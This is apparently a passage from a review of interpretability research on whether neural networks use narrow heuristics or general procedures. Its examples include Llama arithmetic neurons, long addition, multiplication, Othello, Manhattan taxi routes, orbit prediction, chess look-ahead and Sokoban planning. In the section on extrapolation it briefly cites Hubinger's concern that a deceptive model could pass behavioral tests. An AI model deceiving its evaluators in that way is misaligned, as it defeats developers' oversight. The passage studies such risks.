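The heuristic neurons also work in more than one format. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the same calculations written as equations, lines of Python code and short word problems. The researchers ranked the neurons by importance for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Further down the rankings, more neurons mattered in only one format.

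In the later MLP layers, the models relied mostly on the shared neurons for addition and subtraction. When the researchers fixed the other neurons in those layers at their average activity, the models retained nearly all of their performance on both tasks. When they instead fixed only the shared neurons, performance dropped sharply.

The researchers then looked for calculations that Llama3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another, such as a subtraction it might solve in a word problem but not in an equation. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come mainly from different activity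 in the same circuit rather than from a different circuit.

The repairs show that the later layers read the answer from these neurons in the same way whatever the format, but not that the model calculates the answer in the same way. The successful run contained the same two numbers as the failed one, so both had the same correct answer. The neurons are in layers where the answer is forming or has already formed, so copying their activity into the failed run may just copy the answer.

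The neurons' labels also vary between formats. On average, 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats; the figure was 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. Most of the rest kept some labels and changed others.

A model can be more accurate in some formats than in others even when they share these neurons. Llama3-8B solves 97% of one set of multiplications when they appear as code, 75% as equations and 65% as word problems. If the neurons can produce the right answer in code, they probably receive worse information from earlier parts of the model in the other formats.

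Reuse across formats is also compatible with a bag of heuristics. Attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last token before the later MLPs act on them. If that information looks similar in all three formats, the later layers will respond to it similarly, whether they contain a lookup table, a bag of heuristics or an algorithm. These experiments show that the machinery doesn't depend much on the surrounding text. Testing whether it depends on the particular numbers requires changing them, most obviously by making them longer.

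### Longer sums

Column addition works for numbers of any length, but long numbers are harder for a language model because it usually writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The sum of 444,444 and 555,555 is 999,999, but adding 1 to the first number changes the result to 1,000,000. The model therefore has to work out the effect of the last digits before it writes the first one, and it has to do so in a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are.

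In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell substantially in every model that did not run code, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model added the numbers as though one of them had shifted by a few places. In the other, it mishandled a borderline carry, either carrying a 1 from a column that added up to 9, as if 10 + 19 were 39, or failing to carry from a column that added up to 10.

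The shifts seem to depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. The carrying mistakes looked mostly like independent accidents. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability $p$, it will get a sum with $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 borderline carries. Even if the model got 99% of these right, it would still get about one sum in six wrong.

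A model that ran a general procedure with occasional mistakes would produce this pattern. So might a model that used rough estimates to decide whether to carry, since small errors in an estimate matter most near the boundary between carrying and not carrying. The errors alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that falling accuracy on long numbers doesn't prove a model uses a bag of heuristics.

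### Why multiplication is harder

Multiplication involves many more intermediate results. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, the column method computes

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{t_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_k$ is the running total for column $k$, $c_k$ is the digit of the answer and $r_k$ is the carry, which starts at 0. For 12 × 34, the last column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The next gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The last step gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

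When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right in the answer depends directly on the products of four pairs of digits, and on six other such products through the carry. This helps explain why models do worst on the middle digits.

In 2023, failure on longer numbers looked like a basic limit of language models. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it far longer did not produce the late jump in accuracy seen in grokking. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from similar problems and had not learned a general method for multiplying.

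The limit is higher for later models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models tested solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps. Leading models still could not solve five-digit multiplications this way.

Models' wrong answers to multiplication problems are often partly right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small open models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 56% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance.

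This would make sense if the model used partly separate means to estimate the size of the answer, determine which digits were even, and find the exact digits. Bolton and colleagues suggest a connection with Fourier features, which include a circle of period 2. But they did not examine the model's internal activity, and similarly sized models from Meta and Google showed no such pattern.

### Learning the procedure

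Ordinary training can fail to teach a transformer a good procedure for multiplication, even when the network is capable of carrying it out. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on problems and answers, a network got less than 1% of the products completely right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It soon learned the two rightmost digits of the answer and the leftmost digit, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. A network with twelve layers did no better.

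The researchers trained a second network of the same size on examples that included the intermediate steps. They removed some of the steps after each round of training until only the problem and the answer were left. This network got 100% of the products right without writing out any steps.

The network's first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier token positions. The second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. The network also represented digits with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern of this kind in the network that had failed.

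As a more direct remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the running total $t_k$ for each column, and it reached 99% accuracy. The difficulty therefore lay in the training, where small adjustments to the weights had not led the network toward the products it was missing for the middle digits. The study used only four-digit numbers, so it doesn't show whether the successful networks' method would extend to longer ones.

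In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the problem comes from writing numbers in a line and giving them to a transformer. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, so that adding and carrying involved only neighboring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the local rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. By applying the rule repeatedly, it got every tested product right, even for numbers with 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

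A small transformer learned each step perfectly on the same grid, but failed on larger grids when it had to repeat the step many times. The successful network used a grid that already contained the product of every pair of digits, so it only had to add and carry. It also rounded its results to whole numbers after every step so that small errors could not build up. The experiment shows how simple the procedure can be in a suitable layout, but not that a language model could learn it from text.

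Even when researchers teach a network the steps of an algorithm, the network may not follow them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied a graph network that learns to sort numbers. Each number has its own node, and all the nodes exchange information at every step. Training rewards the network for the final order and also for reproducing the intermediate states of insertion sort, which takes one number at a time and moves it left past any larger ones.

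The network learned to produce the final order but reproduced the intermediate states poorly. The researchers decoded its internal state after each step with the part of the network that normally reads out the final result. For 64 lists of 16 numbers, this gave a sorted list in 13 cases after step 3 and in 32 cases after step 4. Insertion sort did not finish sorting any of these lists before step 14.

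Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this a shortcut. It clearly departs from the steps the network was supposed to learn, but it isn't necessarily a collection of narrow rules. Because all the nodes can exchange information at once, the network could use a general sorting method, such as counting how many numbers are smaller than each one. The experiment does not show which method the network used.

They then built a version that had to follow insertion sort more closely. It could swap only neighboring numbers, and after every step it had to reduce each node's state to one of a few fixed roles, such as "the number now being moved". After training on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. But it needed an extra training signal to learn when a number had reached its place, and without that signal it could not sort even lists of 16. Like Wei, they got a procedure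 that worked at every tested length by building much of it into the network.

### Written steps and tools

A language model can get around many of these limits by writing out its work. Each intermediate result becomes part of the input to the next pass through the model's layers. The model can then split a long multiplication into small ones that a single pass handles well, and take more steps when the numbers are longer.

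A model may find 7 × 8 with a lookup table or a bag of heuristics and still follow the column method in its written work. Together, the written steps form a general algorithm, even though no single pass contains one. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not use column addition when it answered 36 + 59 immediately, but its explanation shows that it could have written out the method first.

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplications with every step written out, but it still failed on problems larger than those in its training data. They suggested that errors in early steps would inevitably build up as problems became longer.

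Models trained to reason at length have weakened that conclusion, though they write many tokens and still make mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tests such models on arithmetic in decimal and in base 7, where 6 + 5 is 14 and memorized decimal sums are of little direct use. The models wrote an average of about 2,700 tokens for a decimal addition and 7,400 for a base 7 multiplication. In one set of these multiplications, R1-14B solved only 14% of the problems on its first attempt but 84% at least once in 32 attempts. It could evidently do the calculation, but it rarely completed all the steps without a mistake.

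The written steps may not include everything the model does. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 became more accurate when given filler tokens that contained no information about the problem. The extra tokens seem to give the model more room for calculations that do not appear in the text.

A tool is usually the better solution for arithmetic. When Bie and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro to run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and nearly all of its errors disappeared. The few left occurred when the model didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

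Models of late 2026 prove major theorems by reasoning at length in writing. Bolton and colleagues mention a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and solutions to some of the conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of the mechanisms described so far were found in single passes through open models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, on problems a person can solve in seconds. These mechanisms do not set a limit on what a much larger model can do over thousands of passes, when it can store results, check them and start again.

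Researchers now measure what models can do without written steps as a separate ability. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time when it writes no reasoning. Findings about heuristics and circuits in a single pass are most relevant to this ability. Researchers would also have to study how a model uses the steps it has written to find out whether it follows a general procedure over a long piece of work.

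## Board games, street maps and orbits

Researchers have also looked for heuristics and general procedures in networks that play games, give directions and predict orbits. Researchers know the exact rules of these small worlds, so they can check how much of each one a network has learned. Several of the networks learned only from sequences, such as lists of moves, without being given the board or map. Researchers say such a network has a world model if it represents the state of the board and how each move changes it.

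### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then become the player's own. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained transformers to continue lists of Othello moves. The one trained on random legal games, Othello-GPT, ranked an illegal move first only about once in 10,000 predictions. Probes could read the state of each square from its residual stream. When researchers edited the board state represented there, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, which suggests that it uses a model of the board.

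In 2024, another group found that Othello-GPT works out what is on the board using many rules that each cover a small part of it. When a player has just moved to A4 and there are already pieces on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 toward that player. This is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the other player, and the network then needs more layers to reach the right answer.

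The group found a similar arrangement in the neurons that compute legal moves from the board. In Othello, 1,036 line patterns can make a move legal. In three of the eight layers, neurons that each promote a single move detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing pattern neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely affected other moves. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics, although they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside it.

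This finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because a network can represent the whole board and still use hundreds of narrow rules to work out what is on it.

Othello-GPT may not have a better option than a bag of heuristics. The obvious algorithm replays the game one move at a time, which takes up to 60 steps, but the model has only eight layers. It also can't work out the board after move 39 and update that result at move 40, because the finished board exists only in late layers, which the early layers at the next position can't read. One commenter on the findings said that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If a network performed all the checks at once, they could look like unrelated rules even if a short description generated all of them.

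### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves without representing much of the state of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

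They therefore designed two stricter tests. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same corner with the same destination. A network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and let $L(s)$ be the continuations the network accepts after $s$, meaning that it gives each step a probability above 1%. The network's recall is

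$$\frac{|B \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

or the share of the real differences between the two states that it recognizes. The random program scores 0, since it accepts everything everywhere.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" or "north". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a probe could identify the current intersection from their internal states more than 90% of the time. On new trips, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

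The researchers also introduced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one from which the destination was still reachable. They ran the same tests on two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random games. The last four columns show how often the whole route or game was valid for each detour probability.

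| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

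The shortest-route network probably failed on most routes that had a detour, which is worse than the drop from 99% to 69% suggests. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two-thirds of routes that long would have none.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the network's map.

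The random Othello network is the most informative case because it passed every test almost perfectly, yet researchers found narrow rules inside networks of this kind. A bag of heuristics can therefore behave almost exactly like a correct world model, even after unusual moves, if its rules cover enough cases. A network that fails the tests may still be running a general procedure, but on a faulty map.

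Later work suggests that some of the failures came from the networks' shape. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used networks about the same size as the smaller ones in the original study, but with 48 thin layers instead of 12 wide ones. The extra depth improved performance substantially, while extra width made almost no difference. This makes sense if a network needs many successive steps to track its position. The study also avoided test trips that required longer planning than the training trips, because a network with a sound map might still produce impossible streets when its planning fails. In the original study, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80% on the randomly chosen trips used for drawing the maps.

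Other researchers now use the taxi routes to evaluate new training methods. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, tests a method in which the network learns to predict several tokens at a time.

### Orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

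They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Newton's law sets the force at

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network predicted the forces poorly. In a larger version of the test, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. It found a different and meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of which depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law in the predictions of a model that received the true masses and positions.

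Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses piecemeal heuristics. Their experiment is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. But a search for formulas will return one even when the predictions follow no law, so the five formulas need not correspond to five rules inside the network.

They found a similar problem in Othello. They trained networks further on small sets of examples whose labels depended only on the board, then checked whether each network gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than the 0.71 scored by one without that training. The Othello-trained transformer often treated different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require distinguishing such boards until the game goes on and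 their legal moves differ.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbors. It learned this only roughly, and when Liu and colleagues examined how it represented positions, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds of points.

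They then trained transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. Networks that could see 100 past positions still did not learn Newton's law. A linear probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse from their internal states with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. When the researchers limited the networks to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

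Newton's law needs only two positions because, over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it instead. Liu and colleagues found that this is also more accurate over long periods, because noise affects it less.

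Fitting an ellipse is a general procedure that works for any single planet orbiting a sun, so a network can lack Newton's law without being a bag of heuristics. The procedure would fail if a second large planet disturbed the orbit. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so the networks may not use the force or the ellipse to make their predictions.

### Look-ahead in chess

The evidence for a general procedure is stronger in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, had learned to look ahead. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search through possible moves, but they studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through its 15 layers.

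The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it plays the knight's. The network has a separate internal state for each square, so the researchers could look for this information in the state for h4.

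The researchers patched in activity from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no special role averaged 0.55. The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Blocking this one connection had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles, and a larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

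This shows that the network looks ahead in some positions. The researchers chose positions where rules of thumb fail, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also did not work out the network's full procedure or test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly between positions.

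The network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a version of the logit lens to see which move Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The same tests showed that look-ahead was working in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the later layers, which increasingly favor safe play, had usually replaced those solutions with quiet moves.

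When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight the network gave to threats from the opponent, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But with the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in another collection that no layer had solved, so the change did more than recover solutions a layer had already found. Bold moves work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. The preference for safety works like a heuristic because it is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions, where it overrides a more general procedure.

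### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

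The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it later and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths improved when the network had extra time before its first move, as expected if it was building a plan step by step.

To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's state to indicate that the player would never step on the short route and would start down the long one. With edits to the third layer, the player took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with an average of 27.8% for random edits of similar size. The equivalent edits for boxes worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

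Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained how a similar network builds its plans. The network contains "path channels", each a grid of activity covering the whole board. One channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. The network starts paths at the boxes and targets and extends them toward each other a little at a time. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, leaving room for another. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Clearing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

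Each step in this procedure is as simple as a heuristic. But the network applies the same weights repeatedly at every square, so a small set of local rules can plan a path across any part of the board. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level with the same procedure by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, which kept long paths from fading.

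The procedure also contains a shortcut. The network usually selects the shorter path without comparing lengths, because a short path tends to connect first. The researchers used this shortcut to make the network select the longer of two paths.

### Is everything a heuristic?

In October 2024, one writer on interpretability proposed that a bag of heuristics is "all there is" in a neural network. The writer defined a heuristic as any simple, understandable function that a network learns from its training data. On this view, each layer contains many heuristics, which later layers combine, and networks handle new problems by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The writer hoped researchers could understand a network by identifying its heuristics one by one.

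This idea is much broader than the bag of heuristics in the arithmetic studies, where the order of the rules hardly matters. It would include column subtraction and the Sokoban planner, which also consists of simple functions whose outputs feed into one another. The writer acknowledged that any computation fits the description if the bag is large enough, and argued that people can instead test whether they would understand the parts.

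A commenter objected that understanding the parts may not be enough, since a logic gate is easy to understand but a computer made of billions of them is not. The writer replied that automated tools could help and that researchers would rarely need to follow many heuristics at once. Whether this is true depends on how the heuristics connect. Another commenter suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others. Without such limits, the definition doesn't guarantee that the whole will be understandable.

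The discussion also showed how difficult the broad hypothesis is to test. One commenter cited research on GPT-4 and ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in online text, so memorized rules should work best for that shift, while a step-by-step procedure should work best for small shifts. GPT-4 did well on both. The commenter saw this as evidence of some general reasoning, but the writer answered that the model could be chaining heuristics that each shift a letter by one place.

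### Why some networks learn more general procedures

These networks differ in how many unusual situations their training data contained. A network trained only on shortest routes never learns what to do after a wrong turn, and its training does not penalize it for this. Random walks and random Othello games contain many unusual positions, and the networks trained on them handled detours.

The random-walk network was also trained on far more data than the shortest-route network (91 million sequences compared with 2.9 million) and had about 17 times as many parameters. But size and data don't fully explain the gap, because the varying-traffic network was as large as the random-walk network and trained on 31 million sequences, yet it handled detours even worse than the shortest-route network.

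Varied training can make a network reliable without giving it a compact procedure. Othello-GPT was trained on so many different boards that it had to learn rules covering almost all of them, but it could learn separate rules for small parts of the board. Unlike Othello-GPT, the Sokoban network is designed so that a rule that works on one square automatically applies to every other, which made a reusable procedure much easier to learn.

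Results on a simpler task give some support to the idea that a network's design matters. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on sequences of steps along a line with five positions. All five predicted legal steps perfectly. But when the researchers tested whether each network treated different sequences ending at the same position alike, the transformer scored 0.48, while an LSTM, which updates a running state after every step, scored 0.78.

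Planning also has to improve results enough to justify the extra computation. In Sokoban, a player who ignores the consequences of a push can lose the level immediately. In chess, safe moves work well in most positions, and Leela's network learned both to favor them and to look ahead. The orbit networks had even less to gain from learning Newton's law. Training rewarded only accurate predictions, and when the networks were given 100 past positions, fitting an ellipse gave better predictions than computing forces.

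## The argument that a model without an invariant mechanism cannot be extrapolated

A network can choose legal Othello moves almost perfectly with hundreds of narrow rules. It might seem that someone who knew all those rules could predict what the network would do in positions nobody had tested. One argument concludes that this is impossible for any network that lacks an invariant mechanism, an internal cause-and-effect relation that stays the same when the inputs change. It has four steps:

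1. An account of a network's insides can predict behavior beyond the tested inputs only if it names something that stays the same there.
2. In a bag of heuristics, each rule holds only in its own region, such as subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
3. Researchers identified those regions from the model's responses to tested inputs.
4. Even a faithful account of a bag therefore reaches no further than the behavior it came from.

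If this argument is right, researchers who take a bag of heuristics apart learn no more about how the model will handle unfamiliar problems than they could by testing it. No one seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, but several writers have defended parts of it or reached similar conclusions.

### Nearby arguments

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed requiring developers to show that they understand their models, because a deceptive model could pass tests of its behavior. He added in a comment under the post that this would not help much if the evidence of understanding were an average over a narrow set of inputs. Developers would then have no clear reason to expect their understanding to hold in the worst cases, which is the same problem that behavioral tests have. This warning applies to any explanation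 of a model, including one that describes a unified algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, come close to defending the first step. They imagine a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether the shapes match, whether the faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child uses a general procedure, we can expect them to succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided they feed the arrows into the same comparison.

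The same problem arises in networks. Researchers may find an internal state that represents "the faces match" and use it to control the network's answers, but the state may work this way only on the narrow set of inputs they used to find it. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat controlling known behavior and predicting new behavior as separate achievements.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers may use any mapping between a network and an algorithm, however complicated, they can match the network to any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof requires only a few conditions, such as a large enough network. The matched algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every intervention the match covers, but this gives no reason to expect the network to follow the algorithm on other inputs. An account of a network as a unified algorithm can therefore fail to extrapolate for the same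 reason as an account of it as a bag of heuristics.

### Behavior one level down

The best support for the argument comes from how researchers find heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity on a grid called a heatmap. These heatmaps are also behavioral data, but each records the behavior of one neuron rather than the whole model. The label "results between 150 and 180" summarizes one of these heatmaps.

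The heatmaps stop at 300, so they cover only 9% of the subtractions that Llama3-8B can read and answer with single tokens. They leave out 731 - 573 = 158, for example. If the label is right, the neuron should fire on this problem, but the heatmap can't show whether the neuron compares the sizes of the two numbers or has only learned separate patches of the grid.

The limiting case is a machine that Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The list would be extremely long but finite, because English has a finite number of words and only so many can be typed in an hour.

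Block wrote that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior is enough to reveal its lack of intelligence. Whoever is right about intelligence, the extrapolation argument relies on a different point. The machine searches its list in the same way on every turn, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict its next sentence. Predicting it requires looking at the list, which is just a record of the machine's possible behavior.

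### Simulation and short accounts

An obvious reply is that researchers don't have to rely on heatmaps, because they can use a model's weights to calculate a neuron's response to 731 - 573 or any other input. A complete description of a bag of heuristics would therefore also cover inputs that no one has tested.

A neuron's input depends on all the earlier layers, so to find out whether a neuron in layer 24 fires on 731 - 573, researchers have to run the model up to that layer. This adds one more square to the heatmap. Running the remaining layers gives the model's answer, but so would an ordinary test. Researchers can run the model on any input they think of, and could even run it on all million or so pairs of numbers from 0 to 1,000, but not on every text in which a subtraction might appear.

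People usually want an explanation to be short, cover many inputs, and be something a person can reason with. Faithfulness alone doesn't guarantee this, since the entire model would be a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. Hubinger has the same worry about causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation by replacing the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant. One commenter described experiments at Redwood Research that penalize large explanations and let an adversary look for important parts that an explanation has left out. Together, these changes favor short explanations that hold up beyond the average input.

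Hubinger also points out that someone could predict a model's behavior by training a similar model and watching what it does, without understanding either one. This is a problem for the first step of the argument, because a person can make a prediction about new inputs that depends on something staying the same without being able to identify it.

In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter Park doubts that short accounts of advanced AI systems can predict much. Park expects such systems to be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict their behavior without going through the intermediate steps. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating every moment until then, but ecologists often have no such shortcut for an ecosystem. Park concludes that the most efficient way to predict how a complex AI agent will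 behave in an environment is to run it there. Simpler models may still make limited but reliable predictions in unfamiliar conditions.

This argument differs from the one about bags. An irreducible system can follow the same simple rule at every step, so its mechanism may be invariant even though there is no way to predict its behavior without running every step. If Park is right, an invariant mechanism is not enough for prediction.

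Several commenters replied that limited predictions can be the important ones. Someone who knew roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works could predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict each of its moves without running it. Another commenter observed that people are also too complex to simulate, yet we can predict a great deal about them from their goals and habits. Park agreed, but doubted that predictions based on a system's internal data would hold in an unknown environment. The answer was that hardly any science can guarantee this, and that predictability is a matter of degree, lower in ecology than in chemistry.

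The replies are convincing for arithmetic. A subtraction in Llama3-8B takes one pass through 32 layers, so there is no long chain of events to follow. The greater risk is that a short description of the computation omits something that matters on new inputs.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) provides direct evidence of this risk. The study trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, and set aside test inputs that differed systematically from the training data. It then simplified the networks' internal states, for example by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar states. The simplified versions matched the originals well on inputs similar to the training data and less well on the inputs that differed from it.

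The simplified version sometimes failed on new inputs that the original network handled, and sometimes did better than the network. A researcher who relied on it would therefore have underestimated the network's performance in some cases and overestimated it in others. Balancing brackets has a simple general rule, so this problem can arise even in tasks that don't seem to require a bag of heuristics.

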